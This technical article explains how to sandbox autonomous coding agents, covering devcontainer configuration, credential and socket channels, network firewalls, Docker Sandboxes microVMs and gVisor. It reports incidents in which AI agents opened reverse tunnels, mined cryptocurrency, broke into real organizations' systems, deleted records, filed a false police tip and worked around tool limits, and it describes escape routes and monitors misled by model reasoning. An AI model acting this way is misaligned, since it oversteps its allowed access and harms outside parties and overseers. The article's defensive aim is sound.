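With a devcontainer, an editor builds the same development environment for everyone from instructions stored in the repository. This can save new contributors hours of installing the right versions of a project's tools. Development Containers, the project behind the format, also promotes it as a way to avoid differences between developers' machines and the servers that build and test their code, but doesn't list protection from code running inside the container as a goal.

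The default mount reflects those priorities. The *Development Container Specification* leaves source code outside the container and mounts it inside, so a developer keeps unfinished edits even if the container breaks. The same mount gives an agent write access to a folder on the host.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` that lets it act without asking first. By July 2025, Anthropic's *Development containers* described the isolation and firewall of a preconfigured devcontainer as allowing users to use this option. Adam Warski, a developer, wanted Claude Code to write tests and code on its own and then submit the result, but he didn't want it to leak his private SSH key or read files outside the project. A devcontainer was meant to offer both this autonomy and this protection, and it worked with the editor he already used.

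Anthropic still recommends devcontainers for unattended work. Its *Choose a sandbox environment* puts the preconfigured devcontainer first among the options, ahead of other containers and virtual machines.

### The fields of devcontainer.json

This hypothetical file sets up a small JavaScript project with Claude Code installed:

```json
{
  "image": "mcr.microsoft.com/devcontainers/base:ubuntu",
  "remoteUser": "vscode",
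  "mounts": ["source=agent-config,target=/home/vscode/.claude,type=volume"],
  "runArgs": ["--memory=8g"],
  "features": {
    "ghcr.io/anthropics/devcontainer-features/claude-code:1.0": {}
  },
  "initializeCommand": "mkdir -p .cache",
  "postCreateCommand": "npm install"
}
```

The `image` property names the template for the container's files. A project can instead point to a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building an image, or to a Docker Compose file. Images can also carry devcontainer settings in a label, and the tool that starts the container merges these with the project's own settings, so a short `devcontainer.json` can produce a container with broad permissions.

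`remoteUser` sets the account for the editor's terminals and tools, and `containerUser` sets it for everything in the container. If neither is set, the account comes from the image and is often root. On Linux, the devcontainer tool by default gives the chosen account the same numeric ID as the developer's account on the host. This avoids permission errors, but in a writable mount it also lets a non-root agent change any file the developer could.

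`mounts` adds host directories or volumes, which are storage that Docker keeps outside the container. `runArgs` passes options to Docker. The example uses it to cap memory at 8 GB, but it could also turn on host networking, as in HyperAgents. `hostRequirements` states the minimum memory and processors that the project needs, but doesn't limit how much the container can use.

The `features` property adds packaged tools. According to Development Containers' *Dev Container Features reference*, a feature's installation script runs as root while Docker builds the image. A feature can also specify mounts, extra capabilities or privileged mode, which removes most of a container's isolation. The container is privileged if the image, any feature or the project file sets `privileged` to true, so `"privileged": false` in the project file doesn't override a feature's setting.

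The remaining fields hold commands that run at set points in the container's life. Development Containers' *Dev Container metadata reference* specifies where each one runs:

| Command | Where it runs | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `initializeCommand` | Host | Before the container is created and at later starts |
| `onCreateCommand` | Container | Once, after the first start |
| `updateContentCommand` | Container | During creation, and when a cloud service refreshes a prebuilt container |
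| `postCreateCommand` | Container | Once, at the end of creation |
| `postStartCommand` | Container | At every start |
| `postAttachCommand` | Container | Each time an editor or other tool connects |

Features and image labels can supply the five container commands but not `initializeCommand`, the only command that runs directly on the host. A reviewer therefore only has to check the project's own file for it. In a cloud service, the host is the provider's machine.

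### Anthropic's reference container

Anthropic's reference devcontainer mounts the project folder with write access, plus one volume for shell history and another for Claude Code's settings and login. It doesn't mount the host's SSH folder or the Docker socket. The agent runs as an ordinary user called `node`, partly because Claude Code can't skip permission prompts when it runs as root.

Each time the container starts, a script sets up a firewall inside it, and the editor waits for the script to finish before connecting. One published version of the script blocks outgoing traffic by default and allows Anthropic's API, GitHub, the npm package registry, VS Code's download servers and two monitoring services. It then tests the firewall by trying to reach one site that should be blocked and one that should be reachable, and stops with an error if either result is wrong. This test is good practice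 because a silent firewall failure is easy to overlook.

That version also allows SSH connections to any address, so a program could send data to any server that accepts them. It allows connections to the local address range around the container's gateway, which may include services on the host. Even the approved sites can receive stolen data, since anyone can create a repository on GitHub. The firewall is therefore better at preventing unwanted downloads than at preventing data theft.

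The firewall starts with `postStartCommand`, which runs after `postCreateCommand`, so packages that a project installs in that earlier step run their installation scripts while the network is still open.

A firewall inside the container also depends on the agent not becoming root. Setting it up requires the `NET_ADMIN` capability, and a root process with that capability could remove the rules. *Claude Code in a devcontainer*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a setup in which the agent's account can run any command as root without a password, so it could also undo the optional firewall. Anthropic notes that operators can leave out the reference script and use their own network controls. A firewall outside the container would be stronger because no permission granted inside the container would let the agent change the rules.

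Anthropic warns that with permission prompts off, a devcontainer does not stop a malicious project from sending out anything the container can access, including Claude Code's own credentials. It tells users to work only with trusted repositories and monitor what Claude does. Trail of Bits recommends its container for untrusted repositories, although it leaves outgoing traffic open by default. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Trail of Bits is mainly concerned with protecting the host's files, while Anthropic's warning is about data inside the container. An evolutionary loop runs code that nobody has read, so it does not meet Anthropic's trust condition, and the reference container would suit it only if the container held nothing worth stealing.

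### Credentials and channels from the editor

The editor can add access that does not appear in `devcontainer.json`. By default, VS Code copies the user's Git settings into the container and lets programs there use Git passwords saved on the host, according to Visual Studio Code's *Sharing Git credentials with your container*. VS Code also forwards the user's SSH agent if one is running. An SSH agent is a program that holds private keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. Code in the container can't copy the keys through the agent, but it can log in with them.

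Anthropic advises against mounting `~/.ssh`, and its reference container doesn't mount it, but nothing in the container's `devcontainer.json` turns off SSH agent forwarding. Because the firewall script allows outbound SSH, a coding agent could push to any repository where the user's loaded keys grant write access.

VS Code also creates several Unix sockets that connect programs in the container to the editor on the host. Demmel, in *Coding agents in secured VS Code dev containers*, describes four types, which carry requests to the SSH agent, Git credentials, messages between extensions, and instructions from the `code` command, which can make the editor run commands on the host. He argues that VS Code devcontainers put such conveniences ahead of sandboxing.

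Daniel Demmel, a software engineer, removes these channels by clearing the environment variables that point programs to the sockets and deleting the sockets themselves. VS Code puts some of the variables back whenever it starts a new process, so he clears them in his configuration and again in a script that runs whenever the agent opens a Bash shell. VS Code also creates some of the sockets more than a minute after connecting, so a background loop repeats the deletion ten times over about five minutes.

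Deleting the sockets matters most because it affects every program. Clearing variables only hides the sockets, and a Python program can look for one without opening a shell. Demmel acknowledges that code could use a socket before the deletion loop removes it, but considers this unlikely. Someone running an evolutionary loop can avoid the problem by starting the container with the open-source devcontainer command-line tool and never connecting VS Code, so there would be no editor sockets to delete.

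### Demmel's setup compared with Anthropic's

Demmel also removes `sudo`, the usual command for running programs as root, and drops all the container's capabilities. Another setting prevents programs from gaining privileges after they start. Because the container has no SSH keys, the agent can commit changes locally but can't push them.

| Item | Anthropic's reference | Demmel's setup |
|---|---|---|
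| Writable host files | Project folder | Project folder, the main repository's `.git` folder, a shared package store, Claude's login file and shell history |
| Volumes | Claude's settings and login, shell history | Installed packages and test browsers |
| User | Non-root, with `sudo` for the firewall script | Non-root, without `sudo` |
| Capabilities | Docker's defaults plus `NET_ADMIN` | None |
| Network | Firewall with a list of allowed destinations | Open |
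| Git credentials | Whatever VS Code forwards | Forwarding turned off |
| Docker | No access | Read-only requests through a proxy |

Demmel accepts the open network because development needs internet access. He also accepts that code in the container can read Claude's login and the project's `.env` file, because he can revoke the login and the file contains no production keys. That is sensible for one developer who watches the work, but an unattended loop could spend a lot of money before anyone revoked the login.

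The `.git` mount deserves more caution. Demmel's copies of a project share one Git repository, so each container needs that repository's `.git` folder. This mount has the same weakness as the writable `.git` folder in HyperAgents, except that damage would affect every copy of the project. He relies on Git to record changes to the source code, but Git does not track changes to its own settings or hooks.

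The two setups have complementary strengths, but Anthropic's firewall needs a capability that Demmel drops. A combined setup would therefore have to enforce its traffic restrictions from outside the container.

### Shared and nested Docker

Visual Studio Code's *Use Docker or Kubernetes from a container* describes two usual ways of providing Docker inside a devcontainer.

The first, called Docker outside of Docker, mounts the host's Docker socket. It uses fewer resources and can reuse images already on the machine. File paths cause trouble because the container's `/workspace` folder has a different name on the host or may not exist there. Any program that can use the socket effectively has root access to the host, as with OpenClaw and ai-jail.

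Docker-in-Docker runs a second daemon inside the devcontainer. File paths work as expected because the daemon uses the container's own files, but it can't reuse the host's images. This setup is safer because the agent no longer controls the host's daemon, but the nested daemon normally needs privileged mode. Development Containers warns that this has security implications, especially when Docker runs directly on Linux. Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine, which still separates a privileged container from the laptop.

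LASP's *Advanced Docker Topics*, a guide for developers at a space-physics laboratory, describes both methods as insecure because one exposes the host's files and the other gives the container too many privileges. Docker Desktop's Enhanced Container Isolation option reduces the second problem. According to Docker, it prevents even privileged containers from breaching the virtual machine they run in or other containers.

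Demmel avoids both methods. His agent can list containers and read their logs through a filtering proxy, but it can't start a container or run commands in an existing one. If the agent needs another service to perform a task, such as backing up a database, he suggests giving that service a small web endpoint for it. The proxy still allows the read requests that can expose a neighbouring container's secrets.

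### Files that the host trusts later

An agent with write access to the project can normally edit `devcontainer.json`. As with OpenClaw's sandbox settings, a mount it adds takes effect only after the container is rebuilt. `initializeCommand` is a more immediate risk because it runs on the host when the container is created and on later starts, so an edited version may run without a rebuild.

The edit can look routine. If a test fails because Docker is missing, the agent might add the Docker-in-Docker feature. A reviewer would see one new line that names a popular tool and doesn't contain the word "privileged". After the next rebuild, every generation would run in a privileged container.

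Other project files can have similar effects, including editor tasks, Git hooks and Python virtual environments. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026) that in most of the failures they found in four coding tools, an agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used.

The most reliable defence is again to keep the settings where the agent can't change them. For a devcontainer, the orchestrator can store its own copies of `devcontainer.json` and any Dockerfile and scripts it uses, and restore them before every start. Anthropic similarly recommends that companies deliver policy from a server or through device-management software. If a Dockerfile copies the policy file into the container instead, anyone who can write to the repository can remove that step.

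Mounting the configuration read-only is simpler. Trail of Bits does this with the `.devcontainer` folder to prevent container escape, according to its *devcontainer-setup*. This protects only that folder, so if `initializeCommand` runs a script stored elsewhere in the project, the agent can still edit the script.

Listing every path that needs protection is hard. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can confine Claude Code without a container, blocks writes to Git hooks, shell start-up files and some agent settings. On Linux it builds its list of blocked paths once, at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic warns that a session able to write other configuration files could leave behind commands that run outside the sandbox next time. It advises users to review writable paths after unattended runs.

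Review is a useful further check if it happens before the host acts on the files. Demmel reviews changes before he pushes them, which may be too late if he has already restarted the container. MacWha's *Devcontainer Security Checklist* recommends inspecting a ready-made configuration before running it and looking for mounts of home directories, SSH folders or the Docker socket. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) extends the review to editor tasks, agent settings, Git hooks and virtual environments. No one will do this by hand for hundreds of generations, but an orchestrator can compare the protected files with its own copies and refuse to start if they differ.

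### State that passes between generations

Developers usually keep a devcontainer for weeks. Development Containers describes keeping a stopped container as the most common practice, though it doesn't require tools to do so. A restart runs only the start and attach commands inside the container, so it doesn't repeat the original setup or undo anything an agent changed.

Rebuilding replaces the container but keeps its volumes. Many configurations include an identifier in each volume's name, and the identifier must stay the same across rebuilds so that the new container mounts the same volumes.

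| What a generation leaves behind | After a restart | After a rebuild | In a new container with new volumes and a fresh project copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running processes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Installed packages and changed system files | Still there | Gone | Gone |
| Agent settings, login and history in volumes | Still there | Still there | Gone |
| Images in a nested Docker volume | Still there | Still there | Gone |
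| Ignored project files and Git hooks | Still there | Still there | Gone |

The volumes let a developer rebuild the container without logging in again. In an evolutionary loop, they also let one generation affect the next outside the archive. Claude Code's volume holds user settings and session history, so an agent in generation 6 could read what generation 5 tried, or inherit a setting that generation 5 changed. Like the ignored files in HyperAgents, these leftovers could affect the agent's score.

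Projects that share a container can also interfere with each other. Trail of Bits offers a pattern in which several related repositories share one container and its volumes, but recommends a separate container for each untrusted project. Each candidate in an evolutionary loop should likewise have its own container, even when all the candidates descend from the same parent, because one candidate in a shared container could change another's files while the evaluator was scoring it.

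## Alibaba's ROME and Anthropic's 2026 tests: network access that was not meant to be there

A candidate running in its own container can still act on machines outside the experiment if it has an open network connection. For example, while Alibaba was training a coding model called ROME, the model's agent mined cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine. In security tests that Anthropic ran, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations.

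In both cases, a model wrote and ran code with nobody approving each step, in an environment that its operators believed would contain it. Evolved agents run under the same conditions, although neither case was an evolutionary loop like SIA or HyperAgents. Alibaba was changing ROME's weights through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic was testing models before release, and no later version built on the code these models wrote.

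### ROME's training sandboxes

*Let It Flow*, the technical report on ROME, describes a sandbox manager called ROCK that gives each task its own sandbox and can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. A small proxy controls outgoing traffic, with a separate network policy for each sandbox. Another proxy intercepts the agent's requests to its language model and forwards them to a model server, so an agent shouldn't need general internet access to reach its model.

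This design is stricter than HyperAgents' host networking. However, the account of the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025) does not explain what the policies allowed or how the traffic got out. The policies must have permitted the traffic, failed to stop it or not applied to it.

The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, outside the training system. Early one morning, it reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfigured traffic rule or an intruder. When the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs, it compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had initiated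 those steps.

In the most striking episode, the agent created a reverse tunnel, a connection opened from the inside that lets an outside machine send traffic back in. Many firewalls block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones, so a reverse tunnel can bypass them. The agent also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of the task prompts asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them. A loop that scores only completed tasks might not penalize mining, just as it might not penalize leaking a key.

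*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The matching logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but weaker evidence of why. The account includes no dates, transcripts or count of affected episodes. Alibaba built its training tasks from more than 20,000 public repositories, among other sources, and something in that material could have contributed.

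The team responded by changing the training data. It built a system that hides hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a routine code edit that nudges the agent towards altering protected system files. It then produced examples of completing these tasks safely and used them for further training. The team doesn't report changing the network rules. Most operators of evolutionary loops couldn't copy this remedy because they use another company's model with fixed weights, so the sandbox is the main thing they can improve.

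### Four Anthropic tests with an open path to the internet

Anthropic's four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional organization's machines and retrieve hidden data. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection.

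The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models ran without the cyberattack filters that Anthropic puts on its released models.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it responded to the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | Went ahead after being unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
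| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Unlike most of the damage in earlier sections, this damage happened on machines that the operator didn't own. Deleting the sandbox would not restore the deleted records or remove the package from the 15 systems that had installed it. Anthropic had kept the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems, which protected Anthropic but not the other organizations.

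Opus 4.7 and the research model turned to the internet after they had trouble reaching their intended targets. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable, because agents often look for another route when they can't complete a task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An evolutionary loop needs the same check, because a broken task would affect every generation. The Opus 4.6 case suggests also giving agents a reliable way to abandon a task.

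### From an operational failure to a failure of the model

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had changed its assessment. It now found biased reasoning (the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing) and recklessness (they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm). It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

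The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers took each tool result from the run, without the surrounding conversation, and showed it to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The two explanations are compatible, since the open connection made the harm possible and the models' behaviour caused it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is the more useful point for sandbox designers. Better models would help, but they would still need isolation. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

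Another experiment shows why a sentence in the prompt can't replace a network rule. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. The original run contained 1,881 actions, so an instruction at the beginning would have been a long way back, whereas a network rule applies to every action.

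### The October suspension

The later cases were less serious and came from a wider range of tests, including some where Anthropic had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool, limits that covered only that tool, like the path check in SIA's Rust port.

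The form was a police department's page for tips about an unsolved killing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used it to submit an invented witness account. The model's instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions, like OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings, does not block what it omits.

Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal, but it still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the new tool blocked every case Anthropic described. The suspension has a drawback, because some tests grade a model on tasks that need the real internet. Still, it is sensible to test the monitoring before restoring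 access.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months.

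Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, from January. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, but it left out a set of transcripts from other runs that also had access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organization. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

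| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's unexpected traffic | Not dated | When the firewall raised alerts | Cloud firewall |
| Opus 4.6 test | January 2026 | August or early September 2026 | Transcripts gathered for an outside review |
| The other three security tests | April 2026 onwards | 24 July 2026 | Transcript review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
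| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Review of test logs |

The last pair of dates comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police didn't know about the tip either, because the notification email had gone to spam.

Of the three organizations in the July report, the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. But automated security at PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package, removed the package after about an hour, without any information about the test.

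The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also detected a problem by watching traffic, though in its tests the internet access was deliberate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI's security staff saw data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on 28 July. They then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found unauthorized actions aimed at real people or organizations in 10 of them. The traffic showed investigators which transcripts to read, whereas Anthropic had to search its transcripts to learn which runs had reached the internet. Complete network logs could have identified those runs directly.

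The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead a monitor, whereas a firewall log records a connection regardless of what the model wrote about it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### Testing the restriction from inside

Anthropic now asks partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. Besides reading the settings, the orchestrator should try to make connections from inside the sandbox and compare the results with the expected ones, because a correct-looking file doesn't prove that the running system enforces it. Anthropic's reference devcontainer already does a small version of this connection test.

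This example tests a sandbox that should reach a model proxy and nothing else:

```python
import socket
import sys

# Address, port, and whether the connection should succeed
CHECKS = [
    ("model-proxy", 8080, True),
    ("example.com", 443, False),     # public site, by name
    ("1.1.1.1", 443, False),         # public server, by number
    ("192.168.1.10", 22, False),     # machine on the local network
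]

failed = False
for host, port, expected in CHECKS:
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=5).close()
        reached = True
    except OSError:
        reached = False
    if reached != expected:
        print("Unexpected result:", host, port)
        failed = True

sys.exit(1 if failed else 0)
```

The orchestrator would run this script in the new sandbox before copying in any evolved code, and would not start the generation if the script reports a failure. The test must use the same user account, image and network settings as the real run, because a test in a similar container proves little. A test after evolved code has run could give a false result, because that code may have changed Python or the script.

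The blocked addresses also have to be live. If the machine at 192.168.1.10 is switched off, the connection fails and the test passes even with an open network. The orchestrator can rule this out by contacting each address from the host first. The script checks only ordinary TCP connections, so name lookups and IPv6 addresses need separate checks. If a proxy accepts connections on behalf of blocked sites, the test should request a page from each site and check whether it arrives.

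A check like this would probably have revealed that the container in the Opus 4.7 environment had direct internet access. It might have missed the open path in the Mythos 5 exercise, because that model reached the internet with credentials it found during the task. A test from the model's starting point without those credentials could have passed. When a sandbox includes several machines, such as an agent's container and a test database, the orchestrator should run the check on each one.

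Anthropic also recommends letting the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation begins, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This can find routes that a fixed list of addresses would miss, but it takes much longer. An evolutionary loop could run this search once for each new sandbox design and use the short script for every generation.

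### Watching from outside

A sandbox can pass every check at the start and still fail later. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which no list of test connections would have revealed. Someone could also change a setting during a run of 10 to 34 hours. The monitor therefore has to stay active throughout, in a place that evolved code can't alter, such as the host's firewall or a separate network device.

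Each sandbox should have its own network address, and the orchestrator should record that address with the generation number. Alibaba's firewall traced the traffic to training servers, so the team had to match timestamps to find the episodes responsible. With one address per sandbox, the team could have identified the generation from the first alert.

The response should be automatic, because an overnight loop may have no one watching it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's live monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An evolutionary loop can be quick to stop, since losing one generation does little harm. A successful connection to an unapproved address should end the run at once. A single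 blocked attempt may only be a program checking for updates, so it would make more sense to record it and stop the run only if the attempts continue.

Network monitoring is weakest on the routes the operator has approved. It can show that a sandbox sent an unusual amount of data to the model provider, but not necessarily what the data contained. The police tip would also have been hard to detect this way, because it was an ordinary form submission in a test that allowed web access. Detecting it requires a monitor with access to both the agent's actions and the limits of the task.

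## Docker Sandboxes and Red Hat's comparison: a separate kernel and a separate policy

Restricting an agent's network access protects outside organizations and the data in the sandbox, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in a kernel that the agent shares with the host. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, now addresses both problems by giving each agent a small virtual machine and putting a network proxy outside it. In July 2026, Red Hat tested the two protections separately and together, and found that each stopped an attack that the other let through.

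### From a mounted socket to a microVM

Docker's first sandboxes for agents were containers, with an option to mount the host's Docker socket. Docker reused a sandbox whenever a user started an agent in the same folder, so packages the agent installed in one session were still there in the next unless the user deleted the sandbox.

On 30 January 2026, Docker released a version of Docker Sandboxes for macOS and Windows that runs each agent in a microVM. According to Docker's *Migrating from legacy sandboxes*, upgrading leaves the old sandboxes on the machine as ordinary containers. An old sandbox with the Docker socket mounted would keep its access to the socket until someone removed the container.

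According to Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), the main reason for the change is that coding agents often need Docker, and Docker-in-Docker weakens a container's isolation. Docker says it wrote its own virtual machine monitor because Firecracker, the best-known monitor for microVMs, does not run natively on macOS or Windows, where many developers use their agents. A virtual machine monitor is the host program that starts a virtual machine and supplies its virtual devices.

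### A private kernel and a private Docker Engine

Each sandbox has its own Linux kernel, and the programs inside can't see the host's processes or other sandboxes. The agent can use `sudo` to become root, which Demmel's devcontainer setup prevents. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the protection comes from the virtual machine's boundary, not from limits on accounts inside it. The agent can therefore install system packages without gaining any power over the host.

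The microVM also runs a separate Docker Engine with its own daemon. The agent uses this engine to build images and start containers, such as a test database, and those containers stay inside the microVM. The agent therefore doesn't need a mounted host socket, the option that made OpenClaw and ai-jail dangerous. If an evolved harness asks for a container with the root directory mounted, it gets the microVM's root directory, which the agent already controls. Each sandbox has to download and store its own images, which takes more disk space.

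Docker documents an exception for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. MCP servers that a user registers as local programs run on the host, outside the microVM, and any containers they start use the host's Docker. Docker tells users to treat these servers as trusted. An evolutionary loop would be safer without them, because evolved code could call a host program with any input.

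### Sharing or cloning the workspace

Docker offers three ways to give an agent a project, which differ greatly in how much of the host they expose.

| Workspace mode | Host project files the agent can change | Host project files the agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | Everything in the chosen folder | Everything in the chosen folder |
| Clone | None | Everything in the repository folder |
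| Mountless | None | None |

By default, `sbx run` mounts the current folder directly. The agent can then edit Git hooks, build scripts and editor tasks that later run on the host, as it can in a devcontainer. The separate kernel doesn't protect against this, because the host runs the altered files itself.

In clone mode, the agent commits to a private copy of the repository, and the user fetches the commits from there. The agent can still read the whole original, including an `.env` file that Git ignores. Evolved code could therefore read API keys stored in `.env`, where HyperAgents' safety guide recommends keeping them. Until version 0.54.0, which Docker (2026) released in November, the sandbox served the agent's commits on a localhost port without authentication. Users now fetch them through a socket restricted to their own account.

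Mountless mode suits evolved code best because old scores, answers and keys stay on the host. Copying results out still needs care, since the evolved code controls what is copied. In August, Docker (2026) fixed a flaw that could allow copied files to be written outside the chosen destination.

### Network rules and placeholder keys

All outgoing TCP traffic passes through a proxy on the host, which allows or blocks each destination. Docker blocks other kinds of traffic by default, and sandboxes can't contact each other directly. Docker's *Local policy* offers three starting points. Open allows everything; Locked Down blocks everything, including the model provider; and Balanced blocks everything except a list of common development sites.

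The Balanced policy is convenient for developers but too broad for evolved code. It allows access to model providers, package registries, code hosts and cloud services, and some of its entries are wildcards, such as `*.googleapis.com`, which includes many services unrelated to AI. An evolutionary loop could start from Locked Down and add only the model provider, as long as the orchestrator installs all packages beforehand.

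As with Anthropic's firewall, the approved sites can still receive stolen data. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), by a member of Docker's expert community, notes that a domain rule cannot distinguish between cloning a project from GitHub and publishing a stolen file there. By November, Docker also had rules that match web addresses in more detail, which could narrow access to particular pages or services.

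Docker's *Architecture* describes how an agent uses an API key without having it. The agent puts a placeholder in its request where the key belongs. When the request leaves the microVM, the proxy checks the destination, finds the real key on the host and replaces the placeholder with it. The reply returns through the proxy.

Evolved code can still spend money with a key it can't read, because the proxy adds the key to any number of permitted requests. The operator therefore needs a spending limit as well. Like VS Code, Docker forwards the user's SSH agent by default, and the operator should turn this off for an unattended loop.

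*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a stricter proxy for agents in Firecracker microVMs. The proxy adds the real key only to requests for named hosts, and only in one part of the request. It also removes the key from replies, because a server can repeat part of a request in its response.

### Skills shared between sandboxes

On 24 July 2026, Docker added a store of skills (an agent's reusable instructions and scripts) that persists on the host and appears in every new sandbox for supported agents. At first, each sandbox could write to the store by default, so an agent could have changed a script that an agent in another sandbox might have run days later.

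Docker now makes the store read-only by default, but users can still give a sandbox write access. Read-only sandboxes will then load whatever that sandbox writes. Sandboxes created before the change keep their old mounts until recreated. Docker acknowledges that all sandboxes using the store share one trust boundary.

For an evolutionary loop, the store creates the same problem as the ignored files in HyperAgents, and the `--skills=off` option prevents it.

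Since August, a project can also define its sandbox in `.sbxenv.yaml`, which may include commands that run on the host. Docker lists these commands and asks for approval before running them, which is safer than a devcontainer's `initializeCommand` field as long as someone reads the list. An automated loop should protect this file the same way as `devcontainer.json`.

### Flaws around the boundary

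stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* (2026), a list from a site that tracks software vulnerabilities, has 12 entries for the year. They mostly concern shared files, network rules, credentials and commands on the host. None describes a flaw in the guest kernel itself, but several would have let code in a sandbox affect the host anyway. The most severe, rated critical, was in file sharing on macOS and could let a sandbox read or change host files outside the shared folder. Another made a folder writable that the operator had attached as read-only.

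Two vulnerabilities from June affected the network policy. In one, the software did not apply the rules to name lookups, so a sandbox could use lookups to send data out. In the other, restarting the Docker daemon lifted the block on ICMP, the protocol `ping` uses. Docker's `sbx policy check` command reports whether the current rules permit a destination. It might not have revealed either problem, because the rules were correct but the software failed to apply them. A connection test from inside the sandbox that included name lookups and ICMP would have been more likely to reveal the problems.

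Most of the twelve published flaws in Docker Sandboxes were in features that connect the sandbox to something else, so an operator who shared no folders, forwarded no SSH agent and registered no local tools would have avoided many of them. The count alone doesn't make Docker Sandboxes worse than products with fewer published flaws, since it also depends on how hard people look.

### How microVMs and gVisor reduce reliance on the host kernel

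gVisor's documentation describes a program in an ordinary container as "only one system call away from host compromise", because the host's kernel still handles every call that a seccomp filter allows.

gVisor is a container runtime from Google that puts another program in between. This program, the Sentry, does the work of a kernel for the container, including managing memory, files and processes. According to gVisor's introduction, the Sentry never passes a container's system calls through to the host, although it makes some calls of its own to do its job. A bug in the host's kernel is therefore out of reach unless the Sentry's own calls can trigger it. gVisor's *Security Model* names protection against such bugs as the project's original purpose.

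A microVM runs a complete Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware separates it from the host. Programs inside can attack that kernel, but to reach the host they must also break through the virtual machine monitor or the host software that supports it. Firecracker reduces the risk of escape by providing only a few virtual devices. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than full virtualization because gVisor still depends on the host's operating system.

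Recent escape tests favour microVMs. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) found that advanced models could reliably escape containers with common misconfigurations, such as an exposed Docker socket. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a model built for security work repeatedly escaped an ordinary virtual machine. Against Firecracker, which runs microVMs, the same model crashed the host but did not escape. That result is encouraging for microVMs in general, but it doesn't apply directly to Docker Sandboxes, which uses different virtual machine software.

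### Compatibility and speed

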